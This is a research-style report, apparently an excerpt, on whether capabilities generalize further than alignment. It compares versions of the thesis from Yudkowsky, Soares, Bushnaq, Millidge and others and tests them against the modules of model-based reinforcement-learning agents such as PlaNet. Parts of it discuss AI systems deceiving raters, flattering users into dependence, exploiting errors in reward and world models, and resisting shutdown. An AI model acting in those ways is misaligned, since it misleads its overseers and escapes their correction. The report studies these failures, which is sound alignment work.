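# Testing whether capabilities generalize further than alignment in the parts of a reinforcement-learning agent

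## The thesis and the parts of a model-based agent

An AI system is aligned if the goals it pursues match those its developers intended. Its capabilities are what it can do competently, whatever the goal. Training shapes both, but it covers only some of the situations the system will meet later. Researchers use the term generalization for how well alignment and capabilities carry over to the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, hold that capabilities generalize further than alignment. In their view, once a system's competence extends far beyond its training, the goals it acquired in training will not extend with it. This report calls this claim the thesis.

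Reinforcement learning looks like a natural place to test the thesis that capabilities generalize further than alignment. In this branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. A model-based agent has one learned part that predicts what will happen next, another that predicts the resulting reward, and often a third that estimates how good a situation is in the long run. An experimenter can put such an agent in unfamiliar surroundings and measure each part's errors separately. Whether those errors count for or against the thesis depends on its exact wording and on what each part does.

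### The thesis in its authors' words

Both original statements of the thesis date from June 2022. One is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Item 21 ends with what he calls the central result: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." His reason is that "reality hits back" at wrong predictions but not at goals that fit the training cases and go wrong elsewhere.

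Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, expects that some system will eventually generalize well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats, and that its alignment will then turn out to have been shallow. He named this event the "sharp left turn". To illustrate it, he imagines a company that trains an AI in games and simulations. The company teaches it to stop convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely and to let its operators shut it down. After the turn, the AI still avoids this self-deception, but its training to accept shutdown fails. The example is useful for designing tests because it shows that Soares counts accurate belief as capability and acceptance of shutdown as alignment.

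Each statement also has a different condition. Item 21 applies once capabilities generalize "far". In item 22 Yudkowsky repeats the claim with a much weaker condition, "once they start to generalize at all", while Soares writes "once capabilities start to generalize real well". A small agent that copes with slightly altered mazes arguably meets the condition in item 22, but it seems very unlikely to meet the other two.

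Both men use an analogy with evolution. Natural selection optimized the ancestors of humans only for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, directly or through relatives. But the animals it produced don't pursue fitness as a goal. Apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, and Soares points out that they can't reason about fitness. Humans can, but they still don't choose their food that way, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. Meanwhile, human abilities extended as far as landing on the Moon, although natural selection had never selected people for rocket engineering. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of taste. Sweet foods used to be nutritious, and a sweet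 tooth was easier for selection to produce than a concept of nutrition. Then junk food made sweetness a poor guide to nutrition. Sweetness here is a proxy, meaning something that matches the intended target in training but stops matching it later. Other writers dispute how much can be learned about AI training from evolution, and Byrnes (2025) reviews their replies in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*.

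### States, rewards and values

Suppose a robot carries parcels around an office. At each moment the world is in some state $s$, which includes where the robot is, which doors are open, and who sits where. The robot takes an action $a$, such as rolling forward. The transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the world then moves to a new state $s'$. The robot also receives a reward $r$, say 10 when a parcel reaches its addressee and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given what the agent has observed so far.

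The agent's task is to collect reward over time rather than on the next step alone. The usual measure is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delivery worth 10 adds 10 to the return if it happens on the next step, 7.29 on the fourth, and about 0.47 on the thirtieth.

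The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy $\pi$. Values at neighbouring moments fit together in a simple way:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, V^{\pi}(s') \,\right]$$

A state's value is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The corridor outside the addressee's room has a high value even though the robot gets no reward for standing in it. That value depends on the rewards, on how the environment responds to the robot's actions and on what the robot will do next, so a change in any of them changes it.

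A model-based agent learns approximations of the environment's true transition and reward functions from experience, usually as neural networks. The transition module predicts the next state from the current state and action. The reward module predicts the reward of a state or of a transition. The value module estimates the total discounted future reward from a state. The planner is the procedure that uses these modules to choose actions. Model-free agents have no transition module and learn a policy or values directly from experience.

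### How PlaNet picks an action

PlaNet, short for Deep Planning Network, illustrates how the parts of an agent divide the work. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced it. PlaNet learned six simulated control tasks, including swinging up a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure walk, using only small camera images and the rewards. For each action, it goes through the following loop.

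1. **Encode the state.** A single image does not show speeds, and the cart can roll out of the frame. An encoder therefore combines past images and actions into an estimate of the current state. This estimate is a compact set of numbers, called a latent state, and not a picture.
2. **Propose action sequences.** The planner draws 1,000 candidate sequences, each 12 actions long, from a bell-shaped distribution that starts with no preference for any action.
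3. **Roll them out.** For each candidate, the transition module predicts the state after the first action, then the state that follows from that prediction and the second action, and so on to the end.
4. **Score them.** The reward module predicts a reward for each of the 12 imagined states, and the planner adds these up.
5. **Refine.** The planner keeps the 100 best candidates, refits the distribution to them and draws 1,000 new ones. It does this for ten rounds.
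6. **Act.** PlaNet carries out the first action of the average plan, receives a new image and starts again from step 1.

That comes to 120,000 predicted states for every action chosen. PlaNet also learns an observation module, which reconstructs the camera image from the latent state. This module helps in training, but the planner does not use it.

Two features of the loop make it harder to attribute a failure to one module. First, during planning, the reward module receives only states that the encoder and transition module have produced. If the transition module predicts the wrong state, the score will be wrong even if the reward module is flawless. Second, the planner searches for high scores, so it tends to find candidates whose scores are inflated by errors. Hafner and colleagues write that a planner can easily exploit the inaccuracies of purely deterministic transition models.

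On the tasks it trained for, PlaNet loses fairly little by relying on learned parts. Hafner and colleagues ran the same planner on the true simulator to estimate the best attainable score. On the cart and pole, the simulator version scored 850 and PlaNet scored 821. The gap was wider on a task of spinning an object with a finger, where the simulator version scored 825 and PlaNet 700. On a running task, PlaNet scored slightly higher, with 662 to the simulator version's 656. Because the comparison replaces the encoder, the transition module and the reward module all at once, we can't tell from it which of them lowered PlaNet's score on the finger task.

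PlaNet has no value module, and no separate policy network either. Its planner ignores everything after the twelfth step. For the parcel robot this would be crippling: with the addressee forty steps away, every candidate plan scores zero and the planner has nothing to choose between. Hafner and colleagues suggest the remedy themselves, a learned value function that approximates the rewards beyond the planning horizon. With a horizon of $H$ steps, and hats marking the modules' predictions, the score of a candidate becomes

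$$\sum_{k=1}^{H} \gamma^{k-1}\, \hat r_{t+k} \; + \; \gamma^{H}\, \hat V(\hat s_{t+H}).$$

In actor-critic agents, a policy network (the actor) picks actions directly. The value module (the critic) helps train the actor by estimating whether its actions turned out better or worse than expected. In the plain model-free version, the critic plays no part in choosing actions after training, so the trained actor can keep choosing actions as before even if the critic is broken, whereas a broken value module immediately misdirects a planner.

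### Two ways to fail under distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in testing. It can affect what the agent observes or how the world responds to its actions.

Suppose the addressee sat at the desk by the window throughout the parcel robot's training. If somebody then waxes the floor, and the robot skids, bumps into a cabinet and never arrives, this is a capability failure, meaning incompetent behaviour that serves no recognizable goal. If instead the floor stays the same but the addressee moves to another desk, and the robot steers neatly around the chairs and leaves the parcel at the desk by the window, this is goal misgeneralization, meaning competent behaviour under shift that serves a goal other than the intended one. The reward is zero in both cases, so the two failures can't be told apart from rewards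 alone.

Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, separated the two failures and proposed treating robustness as having two axes, roughly capabilities and alignment. He conceded that neither axis had an obvious measure. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal definition of goal misgeneralization and the first demonstrations of it. In one, a game-playing agent that had learned to reach a coin at the end of a level runs to the end but often skips the coin.

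Their definition compares two explanations of a path $\tau$ that the agent takes through the test environment. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward function $R$ and averages over the candidates for $R$. The other treats it as a mere device $d$, a mechanism with a fixed way of reacting and no goal, and averages over such mechanisms:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

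$\eta$ is the prior weight of each candidate. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the test reward is low and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average. The smooth trip to the window desk is much more likely for a system that pursues the window desk than for an arbitrary mechanism, and the skidding isn't likely for anything with a plausible goal. But a long enough list of reward functions will contain one that favours skidding into cabinets, so the classification depends on which goals the experimenter considers plausible beforehand.

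Langosco and colleagues also name two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended reward in training but diverges from it in the test.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the definition beyond reinforcement learning and add the requirement that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally count a system as capable if it would do the task well after a little further tuning, compared with learning the task from scratch. If the parcel robot's camera is too poor to tell one person from another, light tuning won't make it find the addressee. Under this requirement, its competent trip to the wrong desk is a capability failure, whereas Langosco and colleagues would still class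 it as goal misgeneralization.

The same agent can fail in both ways. Shah and colleagues describe one that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the guide competently and accumulated negative reward, whereas acting at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

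Langosco and colleagues write that capabilities and goals "roughly correspond to understanding the environment dynamics and the reward function", which suggests assigning each failure to a module. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans the way PlaNet does. Improving its transition module would probably reduce capability failures. But if the reward module is systematically biased, the same improvement can make goal misgeneralization worse. A parcel robot that has learned to handle waxed floors, for example, would then reach the wrong desk sooner, because it plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

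On that reading, the thesis seems to predict that the reward module should fail under shift while the transition module keeps working, which an experimenter could check quickly. But the modules correspond only roughly to alignment and capabilities, and the value module depends on both the reward and transition modules. The open questions are which module should fail first if the thesis is true, how it should fail, and whether its failure would be evidence for the thesis.

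## Deciding which version of the thesis to test

Yudkowsky and Soares give more than one reason to expect capabilities to generalize further than alignment, and these reasons involve different failures. If the parcel robot sometimes delivers to the wrong person and nobody tells it, more feedback would fix the problem. But if it always delivered correctly in training only because the addressee always sat by the window, another thousand such deliveries with feedback would change nothing. An experimenter who tests the thesis without choosing one of the reasons can't say which result would count against it.

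In 2022 Ramana Kumar complained that the two men had not argued for the claim in much detail, and he compiled nine arguments for it and seven against. Two of the nine are that companies will put more effort into capabilities, and that alignment techniques will be shallow because nobody understands alignment in a principled way. These concern the research field rather than the agent, so no experiment on a small agent can test them. Most of the others can be reduced to three causes, and a post from August 2026 develops a fourth.

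### Reality hits back

In the feedback version, an agent's false beliefs are corrected in a wider range of situations than its wrong goals are. This is Yudkowsky's "reality hits back" argument from item 21. The correction comes through gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors. False beliefs produce errors, but a wrong goal that fits every training case produces none. If the parcel robot believes that a closed door is open, it will bump into the door in any corridor, whether or not anybody is watching. If its goal is to reach the window desk rather than the addressee, it makes no mistakes until the addressee moves, and even then somebody has to tell it that the delivery was wrong.

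Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, gives another reason why feedback on capabilities is so plentiful. In *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (August 2026), written at the company Goodfire AI, he argues that being smart lowers almost any loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. If an engineer accidentally trains a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data, the model still becomes more knowledgeable. Even learning to deceive its supervisor may make a model cleverer. Mistakes in alignment training bring no similar benefit. If human raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, training selects against sincere models.

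Bushnaq's argument goes further than Yudkowsky's because it implies that the goal may already be wrong during training. An experiment has to distinguish this problem from a good goal failing to generalize, because an agent that never had the intended goal in any sense has no alignment to generalize.

Kumar's list includes the direct reply that models get corrective feedback on alignment too. Developers train models on human preferences as well as on facts, and they put a great deal of effort into collecting examples of safe behaviour. With AI help they could produce far more, until the examples were numerous and varied enough to constrain even very capable systems. On this view, feedback on alignment is about as powerful as feedback on capabilities.

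Critics of the reply answer that training penalizes high loss, which is not the same as penalizing misalignment. An agent can raise its rating by deceiving the rater as surely as by pleasing them, whereas a robot can't open a door by only seeming to open it. Some add that developers can't fix a faulty training signal unless they notice the fault, and that people often can't tell what went wrong even in hindsight. Defenders respond that human preferences are unclear mostly in borderline cases, and that people reliably say they don't want to be killed. This seems right about harms that people can foresee, but it's a weak answer to deception, because people can't object to something they don't know about.

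The feedback version is false wherever people, or a reward signal, correct goals as widely and accurately as the world corrects beliefs. It is also false as an explanation if goals still fail first under those conditions. An experimenter can set up tests of both claims. A standard reinforcement-learning environment gives the agent a correct reward along with the next state at every step, so the asymmetry that Yudkowsky describes is missing unless the experimenter adds it.

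### Short descriptions

The simplicity version says that the world's workings have a shorter description than the intended goal, and that a learner therefore picks them up in a more general form. Description length is the number of bits in the shortest complete specification of something. A learner that favours short descriptions can be pictured as choosing, among hypotheses $h$ about its data $D$, the one that minimizes

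$$L(h) + L(D \mid h),$$

where $L(h)$ is the length of the hypothesis and $L(D \mid h)$ is the length of the corrections needed to recover the data from it. "Walls stop the robot" is short and accounts for thousands of bumps. It also applies in rooms the robot has never entered. A list of every wall that has stopped it so far is longer and has no bearing on a new room, so the learner prefers the general rule.

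The result is different for a goal with many exceptions. People want their parcels delivered, but perhaps not during a funeral or when the parcel is leaking. Each exception adds to $L(h)$, and a better fit to the training data outweighs that increase only if the data contain enough cases of the exception. The learner will therefore leave out the exceptions that never came up in training, which are the ones that matter after a distribution shift.

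Kumar gives two arguments of this kind. The first is about methods of thought. Simple "laws of intelligence" may underlie all competent thinking, with no equally simple laws for doing what one's principal means. The second is about the subject matter. The world obeys fairly simple laws, while human values may not. Programmers wrote the planning method of agents like PlaNet themselves, so a test on such an agent bears mainly on the second argument.

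The most interesting reply is that alignment needs only a pointer. An agent that understands its world well already has some concept of what people want, because people are part of the world. Aligning it would then mean connecting its choices to that concept, which takes much less information than building the concept. The length of the goal given the world model, $L(g \mid w)$, can be small even if the length of the goal alone, $L(g)$, is huge. Kumar's example is the language model GPT-3, which cost millions of dollars to train but only thousands to fine-tune for writing summaries. Beren Millidge, whose 2024 essay Byrnes also reviews, notes that the reward model in such systems is often a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a large model that does the rest of the computation.

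The simplicity version therefore needs more than the complexity of human values. It also needs the goal to take a long description even for an agent that knows a lot about people. The pointer reply has a gap too, because a short pointer may pick out the wrong goal. "What a rater would approve of" is close to "what is good for the rater" and about as easy to point at. Soares makes a related point. Chimps follow human cues better than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to think that chimps with enhanced intelligence would be more willing than enhanced squirrels to give up hunger as a motive and eat only for genetic fitness. For the same reason, a model's good answers to moral questions don't reassure him.

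The simplicity version of the thesis is false in any setting where the goal is shorter to describe than the environment's dynamics, which is the case in many reinforcement-learning tasks. For example, a reward of ten points per delivered parcel can be written in one line, while describing how a robot moves on a waxed floor takes longer.

### One world, many goals

Soares gives a different explanation. He compares good capabilities to an "attractor well", a hollow into which systems slide from many starting points. Systems can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from many training scenarios, because the same logic underlies all of them. But what the system optimizes for is a "free parameter" of the well, and no similarly strong force pulls it towards the goals its developers intended. Yudkowsky makes the same point in item 21, where he writes of "unbounded degrees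 of freedom" in the choice of what to value.

In the free-parameter version, then, training pins down one world but leaves many goals that fit equally well. For an agent with training data $D$, the reward functions that fit form the set

$$\mathcal{R}(D) = \{\,R : R(s,a,s') = r \ \text{ for every } (s,a,r,s') \in D\,\}.$$

If the addressee never moved from the window desk during training, "reach the addressee" and "reach the window desk" both fit the training data. More data of the same kind won't rule out either goal.

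But many transition functions fit the robot's data too, including one in which it can roll through walls on the third floor, where it has never been. We dismiss that one because it is implausible. The free-parameter version therefore needs the extra premise that the *plausible* worlds that fit the data mostly agree about new situations, while the plausible goals don't. This is often reasonable, but it depends on the environment. If the third floor has a different kind of door, the robot's data may constrain its beliefs about those doors as little as it constrains its goal.

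The premise also separates this version from the simplicity version. Here the intended goal can be as simple as you like, but its rivals are just as simple. This version fails in an environment where every plausible goal that fits the training data implies the same actions in the test, or where the agent's beliefs are as underdetermined as its goals.

Soares adds a stronger claim, that growing capabilities damage alignment. Being switched off interferes with almost any goal, so a competent planner has a reason to avoid it, whatever its developers trained it to accept. Kumar lists this as a tension between capability and corrigibility, which is an agent's readiness to let people correct or stop it. The argument applies only to an agent that can represent its own shutdown and act to prevent it. A parcel robot whose model of the world contains no off-switch won't resist being switched off, but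 that wouldn't be evidence for or against Soares's claim.

In two of the counterarguments, Kumar questions whether there is a free parameter at all. Perfect planning is computationally infeasible, and the systems we can build may not divide neatly into goals and capabilities. Humans care about many things and rarely devote everything to one of them. Useful tools such as chip designers might need no goals beyond their narrow domain. This objection is serious for language models but much weaker for a model-based agent, because its engineers built in the division between goals and capabilities.

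Another objection concerns the evidence from evolution. According to a summary of *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope argues that evolution could act on human minds only through the genome, which shapes how people learn, whereas engineers train the whole system directly. If he is right, evolution's failure to make humans care about genetic fitness is weak evidence about how free the parameter is when engineers adjust every weight in the network.

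Byrnes accepts that the usual analogy is loose and replaces it with a story about a demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago. She gives them a powerful learning ability and innate drives that work well in the Africa of the time, such as pain for injuries, pleasure for sweet food, and curiosity about their surroundings. Then she leaves, and comes back in 2025 to find ice cream, open-world video games, and people who take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Ev's position is closer to that of an engineer who writes a reward function, and she is still surprised. People are still having some children, as defenders of evolution's record point out, and Byrnes thinks the question of whether Ev should be disappointed has no answer because many different intentions would have led her to the same design. Experiments face the same difficulty, because one can't say that an agent's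 goal generalized wrongly without having decided beforehand what the intended goal implies in the new situation.

One can also accept that many goals fit and deny that this is so dangerous. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". A robot that wants the window desk is harmless whenever the addressee sits there. The choice of test situations therefore decides whether the free parameter shows up, and a designer who picks only situations where two goals lead to different behavior will make the parameter look more important than it may be in use.

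### Mistakes that repair themselves

The three versions so far are about what training puts into an agent. Bushnaq's main contribution is the self-correction version, in which an agent that keeps learning after training, or at least keeps noticing its mistakes, corrects its beliefs but not its goals.

His example is a model that learned in training to calculate logarithms but also, from a quirk in the data, to expect answers to start with the digit 2. After training, someone asks it to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, and this habit produces a wrong logarithm. The simulation then behaves badly, or the number contradicts other information in the model, so the model traces the error to the logarithm and recalculates it without relying on the habit. Its goal of simulating the bridge correctly is enough to make it fix the mistake without anyone pointing it out.

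Suppose developers try to train a model to be nice, but some flattery of the raters is mixed into the data. The model ends up wanting to do things that seem nice and also to make people psychologically dependent on it. If it notices this about itself, it may well decide to change, but it will judge the change by the desires it already has. It could drop the flattery, drop the niceness, or merge the two into something new. No practical failure will show it which of these its developers would have preferred. Bushnaq finds the same contrast in people. Pupils try to calm the adrenaline rush that evolved for threats like tigers, because it hurts their performance in maths tests, but they feel no urge to correct the mismatch between their desire for sex and its original reproductive function.

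He says this holds only if the flaws in the model's capabilities are small enough for it to think clearly about what is going wrong, and only if it can see that it is failing. He also grants that a model could want to have whatever values its trainers want it to have, which would give it a reason to repair its goals too. But the trainers would first have to give it that desire, cleanly enough for it to override its other desires.

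One partial answer on Kumar's list is AI-assisted oversight. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, whose decisions serve as training feedback. If such schemes work, better capabilities lead to better supervision, which repairs goals from outside. Sceptics reply that the human judge remains the weak point. They say that in nearly every case, protecting people from being fooled would have to be easier than fooling them, because a hostile optimizer would seek out the exceptions.

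Testing this version requires an agent that keeps learning about the world after outside correction of its goal has ended. An experiment on a frozen agent, one whose networks stop changing after training and which can't otherwise adapt, therefore can't test it. Neither can an experiment in which the agent keeps learning from a correct reward, because feedback from the environment then repairs the reward module too. This version would be false if agents under the required conditions drifted back towards the intended goal, or if their mistaken beliefs were as persistent as their mistaken goals.

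### The case that alignment generalizes further

Millidge holds the reverse thesis, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. He got there from an offhand remark in a paper on training language models with human feedback. The remark was a conjecture that the reward model, which scores answers, usually generalizes better than the policy, which has to produce them. In falsifiable form, his thesis is that a system can accurately judge which outcomes people want in more situations than it can bring those outcomes about.

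The central argument is that judging is easier than generating. Checking a proof generally takes far less work than finding one. Most people can tell whether an imagined situation would be good, but very few can make it happen. Millidge adds that small children know what they want long before they can get it. Byrnes, summarizing Millidge and Pope, gives the example of a super-plague, which he firmly opposes even though he has no idea how to make one. If an AI can acquire human preferences at all, those preferences can cover things that nobody, including the AI, yet knows how to do.

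Millidge also argues that an agent that isn't sure whether an outcome is good can assume it's bad and will usually do fine. Uncertainty about how to achieve something is harder to deal with, because the agent has to strike the right balance between exploring and protecting itself. A parcel robot that doesn't recognize the man at the desk can keep the parcel, but if it doesn't know how slippery the floor is, it still has to pick a speed.

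The argument from judging is good for average accuracy. But a proof checker applies fixed rules that are correct for every proof, and a learned reward module has no such guarantee. Millidge concedes that a reward model may have weak spots, which a policy could find if training optimized it directly against that model. PlaNet's planner could exploit prediction errors in the same way. The module's accuracy then matters at the points the planner picks, and it can be poor there even when its average is excellent. The point about children is weaker still, because knowing exactly what she wants doesn't make a child aligned with her parents.

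Caution works only if the agent can tell that a situation is unfamiliar. Even then, a robot that rates everything unfamiliar as bad will stay at its charging station, so its alignment "generalizes further" largely because it stops doing useful work.

Millidge and Yudkowsky disagree partly because they mean different things by capabilities. Millidge means the ability to act so as to reach an outcome, while Yudkowsky's argument about feedback is mostly about beliefs. Under distribution shift, an agent's predictions could easily hold up best, its judgements of outcomes less well, and its choice of actions worst. Comparing its reward module with its transition module would then favour the thesis, but comparing the same reward module with its policy would favour the reverse.

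### How much autonomy each side assumes

In January 2025, Byrnes proposed that the two sides are also picturing different systems. He describes scientific progress as a loop in which people generate ideas, select the ones that hold up, and keep building on them. A system that runs this loop without help creates its own distribution shift, because new knowledge gives it options that its training never covered. Its beliefs can survive the shift because experiments and logical consistency still separate true ideas from false ones, but nothing similar keeps separating good from bad. The thesis assumes that the system has similar independence to Ev's humans, who were on their own for 100,000 years.

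The reverse thesis fits a system that people supervise closely. When a discovery opens up a new option, someone can say what they think of it before the system acts, and the system can ask if it is unsure. In that setting, it's quite believable that human preferences guide an AI well beyond what it can already do.

Optimists can resist the autonomous picture in three ways, and Byrnes doubts each of them to some degree. First, they can say that humans will remain part of the loop. Byrnes agrees that people were using AI that way when he wrote, but he expects developers to build systems that no longer need humans. Second, they can say that an obedient AI will stay obedient while it runs the loop alone, using its inventiveness on the protein or code it is working on and not on new ways to satisfy its own drives. Soares has argued that such inventiveness requires a mind to reflect on its own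 thinking, and that this leads it to rethink its goals, but Byrnes isn't sure he believes this. Third, they can say that engineers will do better than Ev by giving the AI the intended goal explicitly. Byrnes leans pessimistic, because the goal would have to survive the repeated arrival of new concepts without correction.

His distinction limits what we can learn from systems that behave well under supervision. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for his Anthropic colleagues, Hubinger (2025) judged most language models of the time to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about later ones. He thought people could still understand what the models of the time were doing by reviewing it directly. Both sides expect good behaviour under those conditions, so it is little evidence for either.

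A designer can set the degree of autonomy by choosing whether corrective feedback continues during the test and whether the experimenter or the agent causes the shift. In most small experiments the experimenter changes the maze. That is a fair way to study the simplicity and free-parameter versions, but it leaves out the kind of shift that worries Byrnes, which the agent causes itself.

### What "further" compares

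Soares's scenario contains three claims that people often debate as if they were one. The first is that an AI becomes competent in fields far from its training. The second is that this happens abruptly, with alignment failing "in the same stroke". The third is that nobody manages to step in, either because they don't notice in time or because they can't find a fix. The thesis is only the part about how far capabilities and alignment each generalize, so someone can accept it and still expect slow progress with plenty of time for repairs.

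Some well-known objections are about the other two versions. Pope argues that humans pulled away from other animals because they could pass on ideas at a much higher bandwidth. Language models already have that advantage, so he sees no reason to expect another such jump. Byrnes replies that passing on ideas is not enough without the ability to select and build on them, though he too would bet on the transition being more gradual than a single training run. Kumar's list includes the argument that companies will push hard on every profitable skill, which should make progress smooth and let them test alignment techniques on slightly weaker systems first. If that's right, the thesis is less dangerous but could still be true. Training an agent, freezing it and then changing its surroundings can provide evidence about how far each property extends, but not about speed or human intervention.

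Even without those claims, the word "further" is ambiguous. In one online discussion, a participant took the thesis to mean that accurate beliefs and useful strategies work in a wider range of environments than honesty or niceness do, and saw no argument for that. A defender of the thesis said he meant instead that an AI trained with human feedback on diverse tasks will by default acquire general capabilities and fail to acquire robust alignment. In a different exchange, the two sides agreed that generalizing further means getting more of something for less work. One side thought capabilities take less work because they come with learning to predict the world. The other thought alignment takes less work because there is so much text about human values, to which the reply was that an AI can know what people value without wanting it.

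These readings call for different measurements. The claim about what an AI will acquire concerns the whole range of agents that a training method might produce, and a single trained agent is a sample of one. The claim about work requires a comparison of training costs. For a given agent with separate modules, the range of environments is the most usable reading. Let $\delta$ be the size of the distribution shift, and let $C(\delta)$ and $A(\delta)$ be the shares of the agent's original capability and alignment that are left at that size. If $\delta_C$ is the largest shift up to which $C$ stays above some threshold, and $\delta_A$ is the same for $A$, the thesis becomes

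$$\delta_A < \delta_C \quad \text{once } \delta_C \text{ is large.}$$

This leaves open what counts as large and how to put capability and alignment on comparable scales, but it makes clear that the thesis is a comparison. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted in *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026), calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment because machines can fail to apply the values they were taught in new situations. An experiment showing that a learned goal breaks down under distribution shift would support Pachocki's statement. To support the thesis, it would also have to show that the agent's capabilities lasted longer than the goal did.

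The table sets out the cause that each version proposes and the conditions that a test of it would have to meet.

| Version | Proposed cause | Conditions for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | The world corrects false beliefs more widely than anything corrects wrong goals. | Feedback on the goal is rarer, narrower or less accurate than feedback on predictions. |
| Simplicity | The world's workings have a shorter description than the intended goal. | The learner favours short descriptions, and the goal stays long even for an agent that knows its world well. |
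| Free-parameter | Training pins down one world but leaves many goals that fit equally well. | A plausible rival goal matches the intended one in training and departs from it in the test, while plausible beliefs still agree. |
| Self-correction | An agent that keeps learning repairs its beliefs but not its goals. | The agent can notice its failures and adapt after training, and outside correction of its goal has stopped. |
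| Reverse thesis | Judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. | The agent has learned human preferences, can recognize unfamiliar cases, and does not search for errors in its own judgement. |

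## Matching capability and alignment to modules

To apply the inequality $\delta_A < \delta_C$, an experimenter has to decide what to measure for alignment and what for capability. The usual mapping uses the transition module for capability and the reward module for the goal. Other mappings are also reasonable, and the same failure can count as evidence for the thesis under one mapping and against it under another.

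### Support for the usual mapping

Langosco and colleagues, whose remark suggested this mapping, trained their agents with a model-free actor-critic method, so no agent had a transition module or a reward module to inspect. Their definition of goal misgeneralization uses only the path that an agent takes. To check it, they computed the two probabilities in a small gridworld in which every accessible square was a candidate goal. One policy walked competently to the place where the goal had been in training, and they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized a single path and behaved randomly elsewhere. They concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments and that a useful prior over goals is hard to define. Modules are attractive partly because an experimenter can query them directly instead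 of doing this calculation.

Ngo and colleagues connect goals to a module. They say a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. In their view, PlaNet does this if its reward module has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, but it's unclear which representations the module learned. If the parcel robot's reward module responds only to a patch of sunlight on the window desk, it hardly represents delivery.

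Their example of a system that did learn such representations is the chess program AlphaZero, whose network learned human concepts such as king safety. This supports the mapping less than it seems to. The reward in chess is the result of the game, while king safety helps a player judge how good a position is before the result is known, which is the job of a value module.

The reverse thesis relies on a similar mapping. Millidge's essay *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) treats alignment as "more generally reward modelling or ability to judge outcomes". So the two sides can agree to look for alignment in a reward module and still expect opposite results.

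### Learning the parts separately

A comment under Soares's post argues more fully for examining the parts one by one. It is evidently by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, since its writer's research programme builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a framework she published with Alexander Appel (AXRP, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, 2022). Kosoy argues that evolution is an imperfect analogy for AI because it selects a policy directly, whereas a model-based system separately selects a world model, a reward function, and a plan based on both. She thinks alignment generalizes better as a result, "but not nearly enough to solve the problem".

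Another commenter objected, much as Pope did, that evolution shaped how people learn and didn't select their decisions. Kosoy replied that by "policy" she means the entire behaviour, including the learning algorithm. Selection acted on reproductive success, never on the accuracy of the world models that minds produce. This seems a good answer, because an engineer can train a transition module on its prediction errors alone, whereas natural selection could reward an accurate belief only when it led to more offspring.

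Kosoy expects the least trouble with the plan, because the system can use its world model to test plans in any scenario, limited only by computing power. She expects ample trouble with the reward function. The true one is complex, and the examples that people provide may contain systematic errors. The world model should at first glance be easier, since the true one has a short description and reality itself exposes false ones. But she gives two reasons for caution:

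- An agent that pictures itself as standing outside the world needs "bridge rules" to connect the physical world to its own observations, and these make the description much longer.
- A false world model may be wrong in only a few special places where mistakes have a large impact.

The second reason matters even in a small experiment. A transition module can have a tiny average error and still be wrong about the one door that every delivery goes through. The same reason limits Kosoy's claim about plans. If the parcel robot's transition module is wrong about the doors on the third floor, testing a plan in that module a million times won't reveal the mistake. The search may even favour plans that depend on the mistake.

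### A reward module also holds beliefs

Engineers train a reward module much like a transition module. The log of the agent's experience contains the next observation and the reward for every step, and the modules learn to predict them. Some designs use a single world model to predict both. On this view, the reward is one more thing the environment sends to the agent, so if the module predicts 10 for a parcel left at the window desk and the reward is 0, the module has made a factual mistake. An agent that is still learning will correct this mistake after a few visits, much as it learns from bumping into a closed door.

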